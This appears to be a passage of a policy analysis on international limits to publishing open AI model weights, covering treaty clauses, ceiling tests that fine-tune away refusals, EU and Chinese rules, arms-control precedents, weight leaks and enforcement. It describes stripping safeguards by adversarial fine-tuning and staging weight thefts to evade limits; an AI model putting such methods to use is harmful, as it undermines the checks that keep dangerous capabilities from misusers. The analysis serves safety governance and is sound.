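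Until the final version takes effect, companies must register certain exports of the listed technologies. They must identify the recipient and the destination country, according to MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). This requirement is easier to apply to a contract with one foreign company than to a file that anyone can download.

Even an automatic licence would give the state a chance to intervene. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. Officials could later make the licence depend on a test without creating a new system. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the ministry's stated aims, and it mentions systems that could write and modify malicious software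 on their own.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, could help design that test. Its 2024 standard requires public AI services to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should not answer, whereas a ceiling test would start by removing those refusals. The committee's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework*, also from 2024, goes further and tells developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. A 2025 version warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Neither version sets a capability level at which developers must withhold the weights.

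Liability could encourage testing too. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make a provider liable. If China adopted a standard test for releases, courts might more easily find a developer that skipped it at fault.

### The European Union

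The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers of general-purpose models from preparing the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must make the weights public and license the model so that people can use, change and share it freely.

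Some models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. Kimi K3 probably does not. According to Sharma, its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it restricts use by scale or requires separate commercial terms.

The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users. The developer must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

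The computation threshold would miss some important releases. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, so under the presumption the model would not have needed an adversarial fine-tuning test, although it has had the most thorough one published.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that it recognises that open weights are hard to monitor after release, and emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the model. Its safety chapter contains most parts of a ceiling test. It asks developers to draw out a model's full capability, using fine-tuning among other methods, and to match what the relevant misusers could do. Developers must define risk levels, include a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

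Under the Code, the developer chooses both the threshold and which attackers to consider. The choice of attackers matters a great deal. Meta's assessment of Code World Model, for example, assumed a user without the expertise to fine-tune it. Two companies could follow the Code and reach different decisions about equally dangerous weights. The Code sets no common adaptation budget, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before they publish.

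After a model is released, the Commission can order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on open weights. The possibility of a fine is more useful, since it gives the developer a reason to test carefully before publishing.

The United Kingdom had no specific framework for open weights when Özcan and colleagues surveyed it in mid-2025. Its AI Security Institute has since tested leading open models, but testing a model does not give the institute the power to stop its release.

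### Countries that depend on open models

Open weights let countries that cannot train an advanced model avoid relying on foreign services. Sharma quotes a description from Malaysia of Chinese open models as "something you can control". Several of Southeast Asia's main regional models build on both American and Chinese weights, which reduces dependence on either country.

Open weights give a government only limited independence. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A government can keep the weights it already has forever, but it still relies on someone else for the next version. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Sharma compares this to Huawei's telecoms business, which gained influence when Chinese state loans helped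 poorer countries buy expensive network equipment and they had to return to Huawei as their supplier.

A ceiling rule would apply to that next version. If the United States and China agreed on a limit alone, other countries could reasonably see it as the two main suppliers cutting them off. Sharma wants the United States to offer open models together with affordable computing and finance. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants more American open models and would make developing safer ones a national priority. Such models could make a limit easier for other countries to accept, if the models stayed below it.

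### Summits and international bodies

International statements have mostly encouraged openness. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 includes open AI models among digital public goods. Özcan and colleagues point out that the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without addressing the risks of advanced models. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel on AI that can inform policy but not prescribe it.

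In 2026 the G7 countries agreed to define "open-source AI" and "open weights" separately, according to *G7 Nations Agree on Shared Definitions for Open-Source AI and Open Weights*. The definitions impose no restrictions, but a treaty on releasing weights would need the definition of "open weights". If a rule covered only open-source models, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights and keeping the training data private, and the weights would be no harder to fine-tune.

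None of the agreements reported from Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in late September 2026 limits the release of weights. Hedlin wrote as the summit opened that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. AsiaOne reports that they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other that someone had made a published model much more dangerous, but by then the weights would already be public.

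## How could states agree on a threshold and a test?

Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI that November. If negotiators ever used such a meeting to discuss released weights, they could probably agree that some models are too dangerous to publish. Agreeing on which ones would be much harder, because the answer depends on who tests the models and how hard they try. Tse and colleagues observe that risk thresholds have been a stated priority of international AI governance for some time, but that nobody has yet set out any specifically for open-weight models.

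### What the text would have to settle

| Item | Question for the negotiators |
|---|---|
| Domains | Does the limit cover biological weapons only, or cyberattack too? |
| Adaptation budget | How much computation, data, skill and time may testers use to change the model and to run it? |
| Test set | Which tasks count, and who sees them in advance? |
| Pass level | What score blocks a release? |
| Safety margin | How far below the unacceptable level must a model stay? |
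| Testers | Does the developer, its government, the rival government or an international body do the work? |
| Disputes | Who decides when two results conflict, and may the developer publish in the meantime? |
| Revision | Who can change the numbers, and how quickly? |

Biology is probably the easiest domain to start with, because neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a pathogen. Cyber is probably harder, because both governments have their own hackers and would not want to discuss in detail which capabilities they consider dangerous. A low cyber threshold would also stop the release of most leading open models, and China has more reason to resist that.

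### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration with invented numbers. It does not come from any treaty.

A treaty could require each party to prevent the publication of weights whose ceiling for biological weapons is 50 or more on an agreed scale. The ceiling would be the highest score that testers reach after any adaptation that a well-resourced non-state group could make. The limit of 50 would be 10 points below the level that the parties consider unacceptable. The developer's government would have to test each model before release and share the result.

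Suppose two honest teams test the same model under this clause.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²³ FLOP, about $84,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP, about $840,000 |
| Data | Public papers | Public papers and $100,000 of exercises written by experts |
| Best score | 46 | 57 |
| Verdict | Permit | Prohibit |

Both budgets are reasonable readings of "well-resourced", and both fall in the row of Zhang's table of attackers that includes the attacks of 11 September 2001. The teams agree about the model, so their only dispute is over what paragraph 2 means.

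The negotiators could replace the phrase with numbers, such as 10²³ FLOP of training, $100,000 of data and 60 days' work by five specialists. Team B's result would then no longer count, and the release would be lawful. A group that spent as much as Team B could still take the model to 57, but the margin in paragraph 3 would keep it just below 60.

Skill is harder to specify in a treaty. Five engineers with years of post-training experience at a leading company would achieve far more with the same budget than five newcomers, but paragraph 4 lets a government choose the newcomers.

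### Why neither side would trust the other's result

A government that tests its own company's model has a lot to lose from a high score. It could assign a weak team, stop after a few attempts and truthfully report that nobody had reached 50. A rival government would have the opposite bias, and could block the release of a competitor's model by quietly exceeding the budget. A half-hearted test would cost almost nothing, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on getting round an agreement.

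The rival also needs the weights, or a service that lets it fine-tune them. Handing over the weights does the developer little harm if the model passes, because they will be public within weeks. If the model fails, the rival has had access to valuable weights that nobody else is allowed to have. UK AISI and CAISI faced a milder form of this problem in July 2026, when Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run on Kimi K3.

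A good biology test is dangerous to share because it concentrates on the hardest steps in making a weapon, and the questions alone reveal which steps a government's experts consider hard. Harmless substitutes such as WMDP avoid this, but developers can train against a public test.

Test results also reveal how good a country's methods are. If American testers raised a Chinese model's score to 58 on the same budget that Chinese testers used to reach 46, China would learn that a much better method exists. A government might therefore keep its best methods out of the test, and the measured ceiling would then be too low even though nobody had cheated on the scoring.

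### What governments have tested so far

Joint testing has so far mostly involved friendly governments. The main forum is a network of government AI institutes set up in 2024. Its name used to include "safety", but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reports that it has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member.

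The network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise concerned agents, AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools. According to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants.

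These exercises helped the members align their methods, as a treaty would require. But no release depended on the outcome, so nobody had a reason to dispute a score. Even so, after hosting a meeting of the network in December 2025, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions.

The closest example of a state testing a rival's models is CAISI's series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, including a November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI does not need anyone's permission once the weights are public. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with Z.AI's recommended settings, and repeated two of the company's published results to check the setup. It gave the model a fixed allowance of text or messages on each long task. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.AI, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent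 lower. A tester on worse terms with the developer might not have had that prompt.

To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

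A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

That evaluation produced the clearest disagreement so far. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI placed it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion. But some of the tests were private, and DeepSeek could not check them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That is closer to CAISI's figure, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

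Similarly, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

In both cases the American agency rated a Chinese model lower than its maker did, which suits a government that wants to sell American AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to CAISI. The agency itself was more careful, warning that the measurements had known "methodological limitations", as quoted by MeriTalk. These interests would reverse under a ceiling treaty, where the developer would want a low score and the rival government a high one, so the disputes so far are a poor guide to how either would behave.

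Honest testers can also give negotiators conflicting evidence. UK AISI and CAISI stressed that Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models at cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* emphasizes that K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models, and suggests that the gap with closed models may be shrinking on some long tasks. Both accounts can be right. Even one agency's scores for the same model can change. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, and the joint report on K3 about two weeks later gave GLM-5.2 24 percent. A limit of 23 percent would have permitted the model under the first score and prohibited it under the second.

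None of these evaluations measured the most a model could be made to do. CAISI had the outer safeguards on the American models switched off for its capability tests, but it tested every model with its trained refusals intact.

### Counting what a missile could do

The idea of judging a product by what a buyer could turn it into is older than AI. In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members, to limit exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, and members rarely approve such exports.

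A seller could try to avoid the limit by advertising a heavier payload and a shorter range. Under the regime's guidelines, governments should therefore take into account that payload can be traded for range. Its technical annex defines range as the maximum the design allows, with full tanks and on the best trajectory, regardless of operational restrictions. A ceiling rule similarly disregards a model's refusals when measuring what fine-tuning could make of it.

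Engineers can calculate the trade-off. Consider an invented single-stage missile that weighs 4,000 kilograms at launch, of which 2,400 is fuel and 800 is payload. Its speed when the fuel runs out is roughly

v = u × ln(launch mass / final mass) − losses

where u is the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres a second and losses of 400, v is about 1,710 metres a second. The range is roughly v² divided by the acceleration of gravity, or about 297 kilometres, so the missile seems to fall just outside the category. With a 500-kilogram payload, the same missile flies about 410 kilometres and falls inside it.

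China and the United States had a similar dispute over China's M-11 missile. China said the missile was below the limit because its range was under 300 kilometres with a standard payload of about 800 kilograms. The United States replied that it could fly farther with a payload of 500 kilograms. In a joint statement in October 1994, China agreed that missiles should be judged by what they were inherently capable of. The two governments that matter most for a limit on released weights have therefore already accepted the principle behind such a limit.

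Even allies that agreed on the principle disagreed about how to apply it. In 1998 Britain and France arranged to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen. American officials thought the missile belonged in the strictest category once range was traded off against payload, and the sellers disagreed. The regime is not a treaty and has no court, so each government applies the guidelines for itself. Manufacturers also learned to design missiles just under the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. AI developers would presumably aim just below a ceiling too, which is another reason for a margin.

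The comparison with missile controls fails because engineers can calculate a rocket's maximum range from its mass, fuel and engine without launching it, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights how capable fine-tuning could make it, so testers have to search for that limit. Missile exporters also sell a limited number of items to known buyers, so their government can approve or refuse each sale, whereas a developer that publishes weights supplies everybody at once.

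### Sixteen years of argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows what can happen when states agree on a number before they agree on how to measure it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for the numerical caps in their draft, arguing that such caps prevent disputes over what vaguer language means. The treaty's later history gives less support to that argument.

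Each side had to estimate the other's explosions from distant earthquake sensors. The usual relationship between seismic magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons is

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

The value of a depends on the rock. The old, hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produced a stronger signal. If b is 0.75 and the two sites' values of a differ by 0.4, which are close to values that seismologists later used, the Nevada formula would put a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 510 kilotons. American officials corrected for the difference, but experts disputed the size of the correction for years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

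The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem, so the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of some past tests to calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to take place at ratification, which the United States put off because it doubted that it could verify the limit. The delay also held up the data that might have reduced that doubt.

In 1988 American scientists went to the Soviet test site and Soviet scientists went to Nevada, and each side measured one explosion in each country. The Americans preferred to run a cable down a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This joint experiment helped produce a new protocol in 1990, which allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, about seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

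The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they took sixteen years to agree on how to verify the limit. A limit on what fine-tuning could make of a model would be harder to verify. Better instruments bring both sides closer to an explosion's true yield, whereas better testers can only raise the highest capability measured so far, without learning how much more fine-tuning could add. The two governments also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A 160-kiloton test did little more harm than a 150-kiloton one, but a model released slightly above its limit stays public permanently. Sixteen years would also be too long for AI, where Z.AI went from one major model to the next in about two months.

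### Testing alongside a rival

The 1988 experiment could serve as a model for a first step. American and Chinese testers could each fine-tune the same two public models, such as gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2, on the same budget and compare scores. Neither side would have to hand over secret weights, and no release would depend on the result. The two models would then serve as reference points, like the calibration explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union promised in the 1974 protocol. Each side would reveal something about its methods, but both could begin with published ones.

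For unreleased models, the two governments could run a joint testing facility, perhaps in a third country. The developer would bring the weights to computers that both sides had inspected and that had no outside connection. Each government's team would fine-tune the model there while the facility's staff tracked its spending. Staff would tell the governments only whether any score had reached the limit, and would then erase the copies. The draft by Scher and colleagues has similar provisions for models trained under its compute limits. Officials of the treaty's technical body would run evaluations in their own facilities or in monitored ones. Governments might receive a summary, but they would not gain access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed.

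Such a facility would be affordable. If each of the two teams made ten attempts of 10²³ FLOP each, they would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, this is about 560,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $3 an hour, and 1,000 chips would finish in 23 days. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because the model has to generate its own attempts at the tasks. Getting both sides to trust the building would be harder than funding it. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a way to copy the weights, and a developer could reasonably refuse to take part until engineers from its own country had checked the machines.

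The teams could keep their questions secret and exchange everything else, including the number of questions, the topics and the grading rules. Before testing began, each government would give the other a digital fingerprint of its question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so neither could secretly alter its questions after seeing the model. A government might still write easy questions to make a rival's model look dangerous. Running both question sets on the two reference models would expose this, and CAISI's method of estimating difficulty could put the sets on one scale. These checks would not catch a government that chose topics on which the rival's models were strong, so the two sides would have to agree on the topics.

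Paragraph 4 of the sample clause could then require each government to test every model. If their verdicts differed, the lower-risk verdict would stand only if both governments accepted it. Suppose each government's team has a 40 percent chance of missing a dangerous adaptation. If the teams worked independently, both would miss it 16 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because both would start from the same published methods. The rule would also stop some harmless releases. If each team independently failed 5 percent of harmless models, nearly 10 percent would fail at least one test.

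A government could abuse this rule by objecting to every model from the other country. To prevent that, the treaty could require the objecting government to prove its case by giving its training recipe and data to the facility's staff, who would repeat the fine-tuning within the budget and test the resulting model on fresh questions. If the score stayed below the limit, the release would go ahead. This burden is fair because the objecting government needs only one successful fine-tune.

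The objector would have to disclose its method to the staff, and might stay silent to protect a method it valued highly, so some dangerous models would be released. The alternative is to let either country veto a release without evidence, which neither country's developers would accept for long.

The developer should not publish the weights while a dispute is open, but the dispute needs a deadline. Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. Five days may be enough to explain a suspicious data centre, but it would not be enough to repeat a long fine-tuning run, so about 60 days for the whole test would be more realistic.

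### Would a limit on computation be simpler?

A treaty could avoid most of this by limiting the computation used to train a model whose weights the developer wants to publish. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer a limit based on capability, but they limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors can measure computation and use it as a proxy for capability.

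The reason does not apply to a limit on release, which only has to keep a dangerous model private, whereas MIRI's proposal has to stop one from existing. By the time a developer wants to publish a model, training is over and testers can measure what it does, even if they measure the ceiling imperfectly.

A compute limit would also treat very different models alike, so a developer that filtered out weapons knowledge would face the same limit as one that did not. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained with about five times as much and judged safe to release after adversarial fine-tuning. The limit would also become weaker over time. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) similarly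 argues that training limits would not pause progress even if they were lower than what developers now commonly use.

Finke mainly discusses when an agreement should relax its limits, but describes a trade-off that also applies here. The more accurately a condition tracks the real risk, the harder it usually is to verify beyond doubt that the condition has been met. A condition based on computation is easier to verify than one based on capability, but less accurate. Finke ranks accuracy first, but only on the assumption that leaders fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would care more about verifiability, precedent and their own freedom of action, and would probably choose computation.

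The treaty could combine the two limits by exempting models trained with less than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring a ceiling test for the rest. Universities and most start-ups would then never have to visit the facility. The exemption should not cover models trained on the outputs of a much stronger one, since they would be more capable than their own training computation indicates.

### Changing the numbers later

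Any pass level will need revision as fine-tuning improves. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure for revising compute limits. A technical body proposes changes, and its director-general can make one immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An immediate change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The technical body can test models trained within the limits, partly to check whether the limits are still right. All parties meet to review the agreement every three years.

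A related draft gives the United States and China less control. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If it cannot reach consensus on an urgent change within 24 hours, a majority decides. This prevents one government from blocking a necessary change, but the United States and China could both lose a vote about their own industries, which makes either less likely to sign.

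The 30-day lapse suits training better than release. Inspectors can still stop later training runs if a tighter limit lapses and the council then agrees on a new one, but once a release limit lapses, a developer can publish weights that can't be recalled. A release treaty should therefore keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agree to replace it. To stop either government from using a reduction to delay a competitor's launch, the treaty could require a demonstrated adaptation as evidence and apply the new limit to every country's models.

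A release treaty needs a separate rule for raising the limit. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Companies would also work hard to meet any fixed condition, whether or not the danger had fallen. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Under a release treaty, the organisation might allow a higher biological limit once DNA suppliers in every member country screened their orders.

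Finke suggests that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that the remaining members could respond to a new competitor. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A state that left a release treaty could let its companies publish model weights as soon as the notice ran out. Defences against biological weapons take far longer than four months to prepare, so a treaty on biological capability would need a longer notice period.

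## Could a limit on release be verified and enforced?

Each government in an agreement would need to know whether the others were keeping to the limit. Publication is easy to detect. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a foreign agency could have downloaded them that day, fine-tuned the model and compared its score with a limit, without sending an inspector to China. But weights can also reach people in ways that are much harder to detect.

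| How the weights get out | How another government would learn of it | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes them | From the download page | Whether the ceiling is above the limit, until somebody tests |
| A government gives them to an ally | From an intelligence source, if at all | How many copies exist |
| A thief takes them | When the owner reports it or a copy surfaces | Who has them |
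| An insider posts them anonymously | From the download page | Whether the developer or its government arranged it |
| A state outside the agreement allows publication | From the download page | Whether the ceiling is above the limit, until somebody tests |

Private transfers between allied governments are the hardest to detect. Kimi K3, compressed to 1.4 terabytes, fits on a portable drive, and neither government has a reason to disclose the transfer. A third state might suspect one if the recipient's hackers suddenly improved, but that would hardly convince anyone else.

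The agreement would also have to define how many recipients count as a release. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 100 approved partners, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A rule that covered only public download pages would permit this sharing.

### Leaks that may not be accidents

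In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central site. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Nobody has publicly established who posted the weights, and there is no evidence that Meta wanted the leak. But Meta published the next version openly that July, so an inspector could not have ruled out a deliberate leak on the grounds that it would have hurt the company.

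A leak in January 2024 was easier to trace. An anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and within days Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark. A developer can watermark copies by making tiny changes to the weights that differ for each recipient. Twenty changes, each either present or absent, can distinguish about a million copies (2²⁰). The watermark shows whose copy leaked, but not whether that recipient was careless, hacked or following orders. Two recipients who compare their copies can also find and erase the marks.

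Sometimes it isn't even clear whether anything has leaked. In *numbat*, an anonymous user, burner22, posted what they claimed was part of an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The page gives a total size of 7.72 terabytes in 772 files but lists only the first file. The total is plausible for that many parameters at about 4 bits each, but a hoaxer could have calculated it too. Only Anthropic could compare the file with its own weights, which would settle the matter, but a developer may prefer to say nothing whether an upload is real or fake.

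A government that wanted to evade the limit could stage a theft of the weights. It could then report the loss at once, send takedown requests and dismiss an engineer. An honest victim would do the same, so these steps would not help an inspector tell a staged theft from a real one. Access logs are better evidence if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. A developer could guarantee this by sending the other government a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would not reveal the log's contents.

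A treaty could also make each state responsible for securing weights above the limit and penalize it for any leak, whatever the cause. This would sometimes punish the victim of a real theft, but it would make faking a theft less attractive.

### Guarding the weights

A duty like this needs a security standard. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of protection. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. A treaty that required the highest level would set a standard that developers had not met when RAND published the report.

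One useful measure, which Anthropic began using in 2025, is to cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy 1.4 terabytes in about three hours. At 10 megabits a second it would take 13 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap would not stop an employee with access to the machines from carrying out a drive.

Mistakes can expose files too. Anthropic accidentally published more than 512,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error (Trent, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). The company quickly withdrew the package, but the code had already reached public sites, where one copy soon had 82,000 forks (copies that other users make to work on). The package contained no weights, which are far larger and so harder to publish by accident.

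A release limit would make good security more important, because it would keep the most dangerous models private and outsiders could get their weights only by stealing them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* similarly observed in April 2026 that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights had risen with the arrival of Claude Mythos.

### Why penalties have to work in advance

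Detecting a release does not undo it, because people may already have downloaded the weights. Hugging Face recorded about 13,700 downloads of GLM-5.3 a day over one month. At that rate, a site that removed a model six hours after it appeared would already have served about 3,400 downloads. Many would be repeats or automated, but one copy is enough for someone to start sharing the model by torrent.

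Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats delay as less of a problem, at least for cybercrime. It argues that if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. That is plausible for harm that builds up over months, but the ban would stop only later releases, and the criminals would keep the model that caused the damage. Waiting for evidence of harm is a much worse policy for a pandemic, which could begin with one attack.

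Penalties therefore have to discourage developers before they publish. If a developer expects to gain G from a release, and faces a chance p of paying a penalty F, the penalty deters it when

p × F > G

If a company publishes model weights under its own name, the authorities can almost certainly prove who released them, so a penalty only has to exceed the company's gain to deter the release. If they had a 5 percent chance of proving who arranged an anonymous leak, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain.

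Existing fines may be too small to deter even open releases. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €1 billion at most €30 million. If publishing a model brought in €100 million of cloud business, the company could pay the fine and still profit. A court could instead strip the company of what it gained or hold executives personally liable.

Only a government with power over the company or its assets can collect a penalty. The threat of one may not deter a start-up with nothing to lose, and a developer acting on its government's wishes is unlikely to be penalized at home. In the United States, a penalty for publishing weights would also raise the question of whether weights are speech, which Vagle considers unsettled.

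### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Once a model has been published, enforcement is easiest against the sites that distribute it. A government can order a site within its jurisdiction to remove a file, but this doesn't remove private copies or those available through torrents and foreign sites. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm.

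Governments can also forbid cloud companies to host a prohibited model. Such a ban has more effect on large models. Without a commercial host, someone who wanted to ask Kimi K3 a few questions would have to rent 18 H100s for about $54 an hour and set up the software. That would deter many amateurs, but a criminal group could afford it, and the company renting out the chips might not know which model was running on them.

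Honest users would bear much of the burden. An article in Lawfare opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because defenders use them. It describes a company that ran one on its own machines to respond to an attack. The company did in hours what usually takes days, and did not have to send sensitive data elsewhere. A ban on commercial hosting would still allow this, but a smaller company without suitable hardware could no longer use such a model.

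### Export controls and chokepoints

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The article opens with a control on two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers.

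The order worked because one company held the weights. No official could have had the same effect on GLM-5.3 after its release. But the order was crude, and its legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote access to a model as a controlled release. Until then, the department had consistently held that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

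A control on weights that are already public has no point at which someone can refuse access. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. A release limit would have to act on unpublished weights and chips, where someone can still refuse access.

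Chips matter most for a state that refuses to join a limit on release. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that if other countries able to develop such models don't restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. It adds that restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. China's participation would matter most at present. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. Webster observes that Chinese companies have kept publishing since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, despite repeated predictions that Beijing would stop them.

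Countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines can withhold them from a state outside the agreement, and countries that host large data centres can refuse to rent it computing power. Unlike a takedown order, these controls can prevent a dangerous release by stopping the model from being trained. But they work slowly, and they don't cover chips already sold or chips a country makes for itself. They also don't stop anyone from training adapters, which takes few chips.

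### Fingerprints

To enforce a control on derivatives, officials need to know which model each one was built from. The American export rule of January 2025 covered a closed model built from an open one only if the extra training exceeded a set amount relative to the original, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calculates that this exempted virtually all derivatives. To apply the rule to the rest, officials would first have had to establish which open model a company had started from.

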